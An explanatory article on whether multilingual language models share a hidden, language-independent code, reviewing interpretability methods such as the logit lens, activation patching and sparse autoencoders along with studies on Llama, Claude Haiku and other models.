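# Whether language models have a single hidden language beneath English

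## The claim and the tools used to test it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Between input and output, it works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Many models handle dozens of human languages, and a model that can name the opposite of "small" in English can usually do it in French and Chinese too. Such a model might hold separate knowledge for each language. A more popular explanation is that it converts text in any language into one internal code, works in that code, and converts the result into a human language only at the end.

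Some sources state this claim much more strongly than others. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages", and took this to suggest "a kind of universal 'language of thought'". That phrase comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that humans think in an inner code with its own words and grammar. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* presented the same research as support for the theory that models "think" in a non-linguistic space common to all languages. The independent blogger dnhkng, after experiments on four models, stated the claim without qualification: "Language is I/O [input and output]. Thought happens somewhere else entirely." *Do Llamas Work in English?*, a 2024 paper by Wendler and colleagues, instead describes an abstract "concept space" that lies closer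 to English than to other languages.

The strongest version of the claim combines six independent statements. For each one, we can imagine a model for which it is false and the other five are true.

1. *Human languages share the internal states.* A sentence and its translation produce internal vectors that can stand in for each other. Imagine a model with two private codes, one for European languages and one for Asian languages, each as orderly as the claim requires, and suppose that every other model has the same two. Only the sharing fails.
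2. *The states are not English.* Imagine a model that turns all input into plain English sentences, works on those, and translates back at the end, as does every other model. It has one common code with a grammar and a fixed stock of words. The code just happens to be English.
3. *The states have the structure of a language.* They consist of reusable parts that combine by rules, so that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same parts in a different arrangement. Now imagine a model that gives every complete thought a serial number, identical across languages and across models. The two dog sentences have nothing in common. Each number is one indivisible part, so even its decomposition is unique, if trivially so.
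4. *Meaning comes apart from surface and habit.* A researcher could remove whatever stems from tokenization (the way software cuts text into pieces), from the training data, from tone and from the manners of a chat assistant, and keep the meaning. This fails for a code whose symbol for "doctor" in a polite reply has no part in common with its symbol for "doctor" in a curt one. If every model fuses concept and tone in the same way, the rest of the claim can still hold.
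5. *The states have one correct decomposition.* Suppose that two different inventories of parts rebuild every state equally well, each with its own rules of combination, just as "north and east" and "northeast and northwest" both fix a point on a map. Nothing in the model's behaviour favours either inventory.
6. *Every model has the same code.* Imagine a model that meets all the other conditions, and a second model, trained from another random starting point, that meets them too, but with different concepts and different rules, so that no dictionary between the two codes exists.

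Evidence for one statement is therefore not evidence for the next. Anthropic supported its remark by translating simple sentences and tracing the overlap in how Claude processed them. That overlap is evidence of shared processing, but a "language of thought" would also need to have structure.

### The interlingua

Builders of translation software call such a common code an interlingua. It appeals to them partly because it reduces the number of translation systems they need. Google Translate covered 103 languages in 2016, and translating each one directly into every other would take 10,506 systems. With an interlingua, 103 systems translating into it and 103 translating out of it would be enough.

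In November 2016, Google engineers Schuster, Johnson and Thorat reported in *Zero-Shot Translation with Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* that one of the company's neural networks seemed to have developed an interlingua without anyone designing it. The network handled several language pairs, and an extra token at the start of the input specified the target language. After training on Japanese–English and Korean–English examples, it could also translate between Korean and Japanese, though it had seen no examples of that pair.

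The accompanying paper, *Google’s Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), examined the network's internal vectors for 74 triples of phrases with the same meaning in English, Japanese and Korean. The network translated each phrase into the other two languages, producing one vector at every step, 9,978 in all. When projected into three dimensions, the vectors clustered by meaning across languages. Schuster and colleagues read this as "a sign of existence of an interlingua in the network".

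The same paper contains a counter-example. A model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish then translated directly from Portuguese to Spanish. Many of these translations formed a cluster separate from the trained directions, and those tended to be worse. A model trained on those two directions scored 21.62 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 30.91 for translating through English in two steps. The gap was proportionally wider for Spanish to Japanese, at 9.14 against 18.00. In the abstract of the journal version, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2017) wrote only that their analyses hint at a universal interlingua. Some press reports were less careful. MultiLingual's *Why zero-shot translation may be the most important MT development in localization* lists among the "hyperbolic claims" of the time that Google's system had invented its own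 language. The clusters could not have shown that, because translations of one sentence would also cluster in the imaginary model with serial numbers, which has no grammar.

### One sentence through a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, a different design from Google's 2016 translator. A good model continues the sentence "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

Software first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. These can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, as Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model on which researchers developed several of the tools below, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Software may well split a rare word like "Colosseum" into several tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is 1,600 numbers long in the largest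 GPT-2.

From here on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. With $h_\ell$ for the hidden state, meaning the value of that vector at layer $\ell$, the update is

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $F_\ell$ is whatever the layer computes. A layer has two kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information within one position. Both matter for the Colosseum. The vector at the last position starts out as the vector for "in", which has nothing to do with Italy. Attention has to bring information about the landmark over from earlier positions, and somewhere along the way the layers have to supply the city.

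After the last layer $L$, a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) writes this as

$$\text{logits} = W_U h_L + b,$$

with $b$ a constant vector. The matrix has one row per token, and the score (the logit) measures how well the hidden state lines up with that row. A further function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

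The vector at a single position thus contains some information about the token the model has just processed, the context, and the next token. If there is a hidden language, it is mixed in with this information.

### Reading hidden states with the logit lens

The unembedding is built for the final hidden state. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied it to the earlier ones, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the formula for this logit lens:

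$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U.$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and the matrix is on the right because the formula treats vectors as rows. The model's output comes from $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add. The lens sets those additions to zero and gives the token the model would then output. In GPT-2, the early layers yielded nonsense or rough guesses of the right kind of word. By the middle layers the guess was often sensible, and the later layers refined it.

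A poor reading from the lens is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The post describes a hypothetical model that rotates all its vectors at every layer and still computes exactly what GPT-2 computes. The lens would return gibberish for this model, even though no information would be missing. GPT-2 itself, given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The network must have carried the word in some form that the unembedding does not decode.

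Belrose and colleagues found larger failures. For two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family. Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the hidden state through a learned linear map and shift for its layer:

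$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

They fit $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the result match the model's final output as closely as possible. This predicts the model's output much better, but it may also bias the reading towards the language of that output, which is a drawback for anyone looking for a hidden language.

A more important limit here is that both lenses can return only tokens. Even if a model's state for "flower" were perfectly language-neutral, a lens would still turn it into a token, and in a model trained mostly on English that token would probably be English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a third method to the same hidden states. The third method doesn't use the vocabulary, and instead compares each state with the regions that states from each language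 usually occupy. The three methods gave systematically different estimates of which language the model was working in. An English reading from the logit lens is therefore evidence of how a state lines up with English output tokens, and only indirect evidence of what the state is.

### Present in the state, or used by the model

A model may not use information that a researcher can accurately read from its hidden states. Most of the evidence on this comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to recover some property of the text from those states. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where a model had picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one condition, a probe recovered the right answer from the last layer's hidden state 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times chance.

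Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on a task simple enough to check completely. The models processed nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. Probes could recover the nesting depth, but deleting the depth directions from the hidden states did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014.

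These models had two layers and one attention head, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about large models. Further tests also showed that the deleted directions play some part in steering attention, so a model may use a direction even if deleting it does no harm. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a puzzle-solving network studied on tasks such as Sudoku and mazes. Removing the directions that probes had found did little damage, or about as much as removing random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models, where swapping some middle-layer states changed the predicted count, although probes could extract hardly any count from those states.

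If a probe trained to detect the topic of English sentences also works on Finnish ones, then some information is available in the same form in both languages. The model could still answer Finnish questions through mechanisms used only for Finnish.

### Activation patching

To find out what a hidden state does, researchers change it and watch the output. The standard method is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the procedure, which for whole hidden states runs as follows:

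1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, for example "The Louvre is in" as the source and "The Colosseum is in" as the destination.
2. Run the model on the source prompt and save its hidden states.
3. Run it on the destination prompt, but at one layer and one position overwrite the hidden state with the saved one.
4. Compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the run without the patch.
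5. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

If "Paris" becomes more likely than "Rome", the patched state contained enough information to distinguish the two landmarks. What the experiment measures depends on the prompts. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, only the language changes, so researchers can use the patch to locate where the model stores the language of the prompt. They can also change both the landmark and the language, then check whether the concept transfers while the output language stays the same. Patching is therefore the most direct test of functional interchangeability, the property that one representation can replace another without changing what the model does.

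The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a state from a run that works into one that fails shows whether the state is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying from the failing run into the working one shows whether it is *necessary*. A state can be sufficient without being necessary. If a model stored the Colosseum's city in both a shared code and an Italian-only code, overwriting the shared copy would not change the answer to an Italian prompt, even though that copy alone would be enough to produce it. Real models do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which later components made up for about 70 percent of a disabled component's effect.

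Patching results are established only for the prompts that researchers tried, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that they can also change with how the prompt is corrupted and how success is measured. Late layers need particular care because a state near the end of the network already contains the results of everything before it, so a patch there may show only that the model had already computed the answer. Patching a whole hidden state also transfers everything in it, including the prompt's language and tone, so a successful patch doesn't show which part of the vector caused the effect.

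### Sparse autoencoders and feature overlap

Single neurons make poor parts, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for better parts. It is a small separate network which researchers train on a model's hidden states while the model itself stays frozen. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with ReLU as the nonlinearity, it takes a hidden state $x$ of length $n$ and computes

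$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation produces $m$ numbers, with $m$ much larger than $n$. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second equation rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each column is a direction in the space of hidden states, and researchers call it a feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives a common version of the quantity that training makes small:

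$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert_2.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If training works well, a hidden state from a French prompt about opposites might decompose into roughly the sum of 4.0 times a "small size" feature, 2.5 times an "asks for an opposite" feature, 1.0 times a "French" feature, and a remainder.

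A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a model's activations as sums of a few named features. A believer in a hidden language would hope for this result, so it deserves some suspicion. The training objective rewards such sums, so an SAE returns them whether or not the model computes with them, and a second training run can return a different dictionary of features. People name each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists this as one way to interpret a feature and intervention as another. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct has no interpretation at all.

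In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a relative of the SAE that has 30 million features. They took the attention patterns as given and added "error nodes" for whatever the features missed. They reported that the resulting diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Features make it possible to put a number on sharing. Feature overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, is the number of features active on both of two texts divided by the number active on either:

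$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose an English paragraph activates 60 features and its French translation activates 50, with 30 in common. Together they activate 80 distinct features, so the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because any two paragraphs share some features, such as those for punctuation. An unrelated French paragraph that also activates 50 features might share 10 with the English one, for an overlap of 10/100, or 0.10. Shared meaning could explain the difference between 0.375 and 0.10. Lindsey and colleagues made this comparison at each layer for English paragraphs and their French and Chinese translations, using unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages as the baseline.

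The measured overlap between languages depends on the dictionary. If the dictionary's training happens to split "small" into an English feature and a French one, the overlap falls even though the model hasn't changed. The overlap also doesn't reflect how strongly a feature is active or whether it affects anything. For example, Lindsey and colleagues studied three prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence on the answer to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

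## Concepts shared across human languages

When researchers report that a model "shares" a concept between languages, for example between an English question and its French translation, they can mean three different things.

1. *Co-activation.* The same features are active on both texts. Feature overlap measures this.
2. *Common cause.* The same features produce both answers. If a researcher deletes or changes them, both answers change.
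3. *Functional interchangeability.* A state from the English run can replace the corresponding state in the French run, and the model still does what it would have done.

Each of these can hold without the next. A feature for "small" may be active on both the English and the French text without causing both answers, because the French answer comes from a second feature that only French text activates. Or one feature may drive both answers, but with a typical value of 2 in English and 5 in French, and the later layers may depend on that difference. Copying the English value into the French run would then spoil the French answer, even though both answers have the same cause.

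States can also appear interchangeable because the model ignores the part that a researcher overwrites, so the replacement changes nothing. Copying a state with a different meaning is a safer test. If a researcher copies the state for English "book" into a French prompt about a lemon, and the model continues as if the prompt were about a book, then the model must have used that state.

### The opposite of "small" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

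Lindsey and colleagues drew diagrams for the English, French and Chinese prompts about the opposite of "small", dividing the computation into an operation (find the opposite), an operand (small) and an output language. In the French prompt, the word "contraire" is split into several tokens, which the early layers combine into features that are also active in other languages. Features for smallness and for antonyms then activate features for largeness. In parallel, other features track the language of the prompt, using cues such as the opening quotation mark, and steer the output towards a French or Chinese word.

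These diagrams describe a substitute model built from features, so the team tested them by changing the features in Haiku itself. They made three edits:

- *Operation.* In the middle layers, at the last position, they suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- *Operand.* At the word for "small", they replaced early features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. Haiku gave an opposite of "hot" in each language.
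- *Language.* In the first few layers, at the last position, they replaced the features that detect one language with those for another. Haiku gave the same answer in the new language.

The first two edits are evidence of a common cause, and they come close to showing interchangeability, since features from an English prompt served the same function in a Chinese one. But the synonym edit set those features to six times their activation on a real synonym prompt, and it began to take effect only at about four times, which is still stronger than anything that occurs when the model processes ordinary English.

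But the threshold was about the same for all three prompts, including the English one, which required no switch between languages, so switching probably doesn't explain the excess. It seems more likely that the chosen features capture only part of what Haiku uses to represent "synonym", so the researchers had to turn them up to make up for the rest.

The feature counts from these prompts also show the difference between the first two strengths. Of the 27 multilingual features, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified diagrams. The 10 depends on how heavily the researchers pruned the diagrams, because a feature just below the cut-off counts as absent. Still, half of those 20 features did not matter much to at least one of the answers.

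The language edit may not work in other models. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) first used activation patching, which copies the whole activation, to find the layers where a patch switches the output language. It then looked for a small set of SAE features that would do the same, but found none. The search covered dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, sets of up to 100 features, and steering at normal and fourfold strength.

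Three short prompts are limited evidence, so the overlap test on translated paragraphs matters too. Lindsey and colleagues chose paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them. The first and last layers were highly language-specific, as expected of layers that deal with particular tokens. The middle layers shared much more across languages. Haiku also shared more than a smaller model did, with the clearest gain for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. Anthropic concluded that shared circuitry increases with model scale, but a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

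This test measures only co-activation, and a feature that is active on one word of a paragraph counts as much as one that is active throughout. Translations by a language model may also be more literal than a human translator's, which would raise the overlap. The shared features for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on English output words than on French or Chinese ones, so a multilingual feature isn't necessarily neutral between languages.

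### Moving a concept from one language to another

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tests interchangeability more directly, using whole hidden states instead of selected features. The main model is Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, and the task is to translate single words. Each prompt contains five example translations followed by a new word.

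In the first experiment, the source prompt asks for "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt asks for "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last position from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. Across 200 such pairs of prompts, the output depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
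| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had happened |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle band, the patch carried over the output language but not the concept, so at this position the model determines the language before the concept. That order may be specific to translation, as Dumas and colleagues cite parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite.

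To change the concept and keep the language, they moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated and overwrote the state there from a chosen layer onwards. Starting at any layer from 0 to 15 made the model write "book" in Chinese. Starting at layer 16 or later was too late, because the information needed from the word had already reached the last position in the prompt.

This looks like a language-neutral concept, but another explanation fits equally well. The model might hold a German version of BOOK and have a separate mechanism for each pair of languages, including one that turns German concepts into Chinese words. The two explanations differ in what should happen when researchers average the states for one concept over several languages. If a state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$, the average over $k$ languages is

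$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

If concept and language are represented separately, averaging across languages leaves the concept part intact and blends only the language part. If they are fused, the average mixes several incompatible codes, and a mechanism built for one pair of languages should work poorly on it.

The researchers averaged states from prompts with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and patched the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose above the level for a single source language. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit has to do with the variety of languages and not just with smoothing out random differences between prompts.

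Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. For example, German "Kiefer" can mean a pine tree or a jaw, while Spanish "pino" means a pine tree but not a jaw. Averaging the two could therefore favor the meaning they share, the pine tree.

The experiment is weakened by the fact that Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. The average included a state that the model had formed while reading the very word it was supposed to produce, which could account for some of the gain. In a further experiment that partly avoids this problem, the researchers patched averaged states into a prompt asking for a dictionary-style definition. For definitions in English, none of the averaged states came from an English word. The model's definitions still matched reference definitions about as well as those it wrote when given the English word in the normal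 way, or slightly better. A separate model scored the match by comparing sentence meanings.

The gain from averaging also appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically for many languages. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) has since used the same kind of patching to study how shared concepts emerge during training.

This is good evidence that the states for simple words are functionally interchangeable across languages. The source state came from one language, the prompt was in another, and the model used the foreign state correctly. But the test words were mostly names of things one can draw, and languages agree best on such concepts. The researchers did not try words such as "Waldeinsamkeit", a German term for the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in a forest, and it's not obvious what an average over five languages would mean for it.

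### Shared grammar, and where it stops

Grammar is a harder test than nouns, because grammatical categories differ between languages. Turkish nouns have no gender, and Finnish has many more cases than German. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared grammatical features in Aya 23 8B and in Llama 3 8B, whose training text was more than 90 percent English.

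For each combination of a language and a grammatical property, such as tense in Turkish, they trained a probe on the hidden states of the middle layer. They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the probe's prediction and kept the 32 most influential. For the same property in different languages, these lists overlapped by up to 50 percent. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The lists for different properties overlapped much less, by 13.9 percent on average. Masculine gender and singular number were an exception at 40.6 percent, presumably because many languages express both in a single word form.

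Next they removed every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages, which cut the probes' performance in Llama to an average of 61 percent, near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features cut it to 64 percent. A small set of widely shared features therefore contains most of the information the probes detect.

Since Llama might not use the directions a probe relies on when it writes, the team also intervened while the model was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. They set one feature to a multiple of its highest observed value and checked whether the translation changed, for example from present to past tense. For many properties, changing a single feature was often enough, and it rarely disturbed other properties. For some properties it was not enough, and some attempts produced broken text. Some features with a strong effect on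 a probe also did not have a comparable effect on the translation. This is evidence that the same features control part of the grammar in different languages, but it doesn't cover everything the probes found.

The dictionary may have biased these results towards finding shared features. It was trained mostly on English text, so it had few examples from which to learn a feature specific to Turkish. Brinkmann and colleagues did check that the dictionary can rebuild hidden states from other languages, but it can still do this well by using features learned from English to represent a Turkish construction.

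*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares English and Chinese and avoids the problem by examining the model's own components instead of using a dictionary. It studies attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention component, each of which can draw on a different kind of information in the earlier text. The first task used sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 had identified the heads that do this. Some detect that "Susan" occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name.

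In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, nearly the same attention heads performed the same functions in English and Chinese. How often each head was active correlated at 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between the English task and an unrelated English task. Some of the overlap therefore comes from heads that are active whatever the text, but much of it is specific to the task.

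In the second task, English changes the verb, as in "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked", while the Chinese verb stays the same. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, one group of heads helped pick the right verb in both languages. Two other heads favoured past-tense forms and mattered mainly in English. When the researchers disabled the MLPs in the last few layers, the model's accuracy on the English task fell from 97.44 to 47.44 percent. Chinese has no alternative verb form to compare with, so they measured how often the correct verb was the model's first choice. That figure fell from 25.08 to 24.19 percent. It was already low, but the MLPs clearly helped with English verb forms in a way that was not needed for Chinese.

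Zhang and colleagues also found similar circuits for the name task in two separately trained models of the same design, the English-only GPT-2 small and a Chinese-only model. Finding the same procedure in two languages therefore doesn't prove that a model shares anything between them, because similar procedures could have developed separately. The result for BLOOM is stronger evidence of sharing, because the same attention heads perform the task in both languages.

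### Shared features that cannot stand in for each other

The studies so far worked with single words, short templates and selected features. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested interchangeability on longer texts. They used five open models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and a set of grade-school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Each model wrote out a step-by-step solution in every language, and the researchers kept only the problems that it solved in all six. At each layer they studied, they trained an SAE that allows at most 128 active features per state. The swap then works as follows:

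1. Take one state from, say, the French solution and one from the Russian solution to the same problem, at the same distance from the end of the reasoning.
2. Find the features that are active in both.
3. In the French state, replace the values of those shared features with the Russian values, and leave all other features as they are.
4. Rebuild the state, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct:

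$$x_{\text{patched}} = \text{decode}(f_{\text{patched}}) + \big(x - \text{decode}(f)\big),$$

where $x$ is the original French state, $f$ its feature values and $f_{\text{patched}}$ the values after the swap.

5. Let the model continue from the patched state, and measure how much its next-token probabilities change at the end of the reasoning.

If the shared features meant the same thing at the same values in both languages, the swap should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They also counted how often the model's top prediction changed.

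| Model | Active features shared between languages | Swaps that changed the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (Google) | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba) | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 1–17% | 5–13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | 4–6% | 9–18% |

The ranges in the table run across layers. Measured by co-activation, Gemma comes close to having one code for all six languages, but swaps disrupted it the most. Part of the reason is that a swap replaces well over a hundred values in Gemma and about seven in Llama. Bogdanov and Huang therefore divided the disruption by the number of features swapped. Layers with more than 60 percent sharing (all but one of them Gemma's) had a disruption per feature of 0.0138, no better than the 0.0124 of layers with less than 15 percent. The layers in between, most of them Qwen's, had the least,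 at 0.0080. This correction is crude, because disruption need not grow in proportion to the number of features swapped, but the corrected figures show no sign that more sharing makes features easier to exchange.

The researchers then tried to increase the sharing. They trained a second SAE, which they call geometry-invariant, to also give similar feature values to all states from the same problem, whatever the language. This raised centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of representational similarity that runs from 0 to 1, at nearly every layer, and by as much as 0.67 in Llama. The disruption per feature fell at all 25 of the Qwen layers, at 14 of the 37 layers in Llama and Phi, and at none of Gemma's 16. Training a different SAE can thus make two languages look far more alike without changing the model or making their features any more exchangeable.

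Two controls tested whether the shared features contain anything about the particular problem. One took the replacement values from a different maths problem, and the other shuffled the values among the shared features. In 14 comparisons, values from the same problem did less harm than values from a different problem 12 times, and less harm than shuffled values 13 times. Gemma's ordinary SAE was one of the exceptions, with values from an unrelated problem doing slightly less harm (0.0081) than values from the same problem in another language (0.0088). Bogdanov and Huang explain that Gemma shares about 90 percent of its features regardless of the problem. This high figure is therefore closer to the overlap between two unrelated paragraphs than to evidence of shared meaning.

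The most widely shared features support the same conclusion. In the four models the researchers inspected, one from each family, these features responded to the full stop before the final answer, the verb that introduces an answer ("is", "ist", "es"), and openings such as "let's find". They belong to the format of a worked solution, and the arithmetic seems to happen elsewhere.

The study did not swap values between two different English solutions to the same problem, a comparison that would help to interpret the failures. Its same-language control replayed a single solution against itself, so the disruption was zero by construction. Two English solutions might also put their steps in a different order, and a swap between them could do just as much damage. The experiment therefore shows that overlap does not guarantee interchangeability, but the difference in language may not have caused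 the disruption. Differences in step order may also explain why the results look so much worse than those from single-word translation, where the researchers knew exactly which position held the concept in both prompts. Some of the comparisons between the two SAEs also depend on whether the states are rescaled before the swap. Rescaling changed which SAE did better at three of the six layers that the researchers checked, all in Llama or Phi.

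*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between active and influential features in spatial reasoning. The study gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice puzzles in English, Chinese and Arabic, such as working out where one object is relative to another from a chain of clues. The languages shared some of the top SAE features when these were ranked by how often they were active, but the overlap was "substantially lower" when they were ranked by estimated influence on the result. The paper calls this mechanistic degeneracy, meaning that similar behaviour comes from different internal mechanisms.

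The pattern matches the drop from 20 to 10 features in Haiku, but the evidence is much weaker. An and colleagues give no figure for either overlap. The models were also bad at the puzzles. On the relational ones, the instruction-tuned Qwen answered 49 percent correctly in English and 31 percent in Arabic, while guessing would get 25 percent right. Comparing how a model reaches mostly wrong answers reveals little about how it reasons when it succeeds. The paper reports SAE quality separately for each language, which suggests that each language had its own dictionary. If so, a feature in the English dictionary has no fixed counterpart in the Arabic one, and the separate dictionaries alone could explain the low overlap.

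### Which strength each result reaches

| Evidence | Strength | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, translated paragraphs | Co-activation | Middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, three languages |
| Lindsey and colleagues, "opposite of small" | Common cause; interchangeability only at several times the natural activation | One family of prompts in one model |
| Dumas and colleagues | Interchangeability | Simple words, in translation and definition prompts |
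| Brinkmann and colleagues | Common cause | Probes in up to 23 languages; translation in four, for some properties |
| Zhang and colleagues | Common cause, for attention heads | The name task; only partly for past tense |
| Bogdanov and Huang | Co-activation, from slight to nearly complete | Maths solutions; swaps disturbed all five models |
| An and colleagues | Partial co-activation | Spatial puzzles that the models mostly failed |

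## Whether the shared layer is English

Even if a model uses the same states for simple words and some grammar in several languages, those states could still be English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* quotes a 2023 article's claim that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". People who say this may be making any of three claims, which predict different results.

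- *Translation.* The model turns a French prompt into English, works on the English version, and translates the result back. The middle layers should then contain English versions of all the words, including "the" and "and", and distinctions that English lacks should disappear there. French has two verbs for "to know", "savoir" and "connaître". After translating into English, the model would have to work out from context which of them to write.
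- *Proximity.* The model works with states that belong to no language, but the state for a flower lies nearer to the output vector of "flower" than to that of French "fleur" or Chinese "花". The logit lens should then return English words, although distinctions that English lacks could survive. In a model trained mostly on Chinese, the nearest words should be Chinese.
- *Default.* English is the output language the model heads for until something overrides it. This claim is about the choice of language and leaves open how the model represents content. There should be an internal signal for "write English" that is the same whatever the sentence is about, and when the signals for the output language are weak or in conflict, the model should slip into English.

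A model could have an English default and still hold its content in states that are equally near to every language.

### English words in the middle of Llama 2

The current debate began with *Do Llamas Work in English?*, which applied the logit lens to the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. English made up 89.70 percent of the training text and Chinese 0.13 percent, which was still 2.6 billion tokens.

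Assigning tokens to languages is difficult because some, like "an", occur in English, French and German. The researchers therefore chose 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are a single token in Llama's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation. They wrote prompts with only one sensible next word. In one task, the model was given four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate "fleur" into Chinese, with no English in the prompt. In a second task it had to repeat a Chinese word, and in a third it had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

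At every layer, the researchers recorded the probability that the lens gave to the correct Chinese word and to its English counterpart. For translation and gap-filling, all three model sizes went through the same phases:

1. In the first half of the layers, neither word had any noticeable probability. The lens spread its probability almost evenly over the 32,000 tokens of the vocabulary.
2. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply, while the Chinese word gained slowly.
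3. The English word then declined, and the Chinese word overtook it and shot up in the last five layers.

Tests with German, French and Russian words gave consistent results. The repetition task was a partial exception because Chinese rose alongside English, but English still rose first in the tests with other languages.

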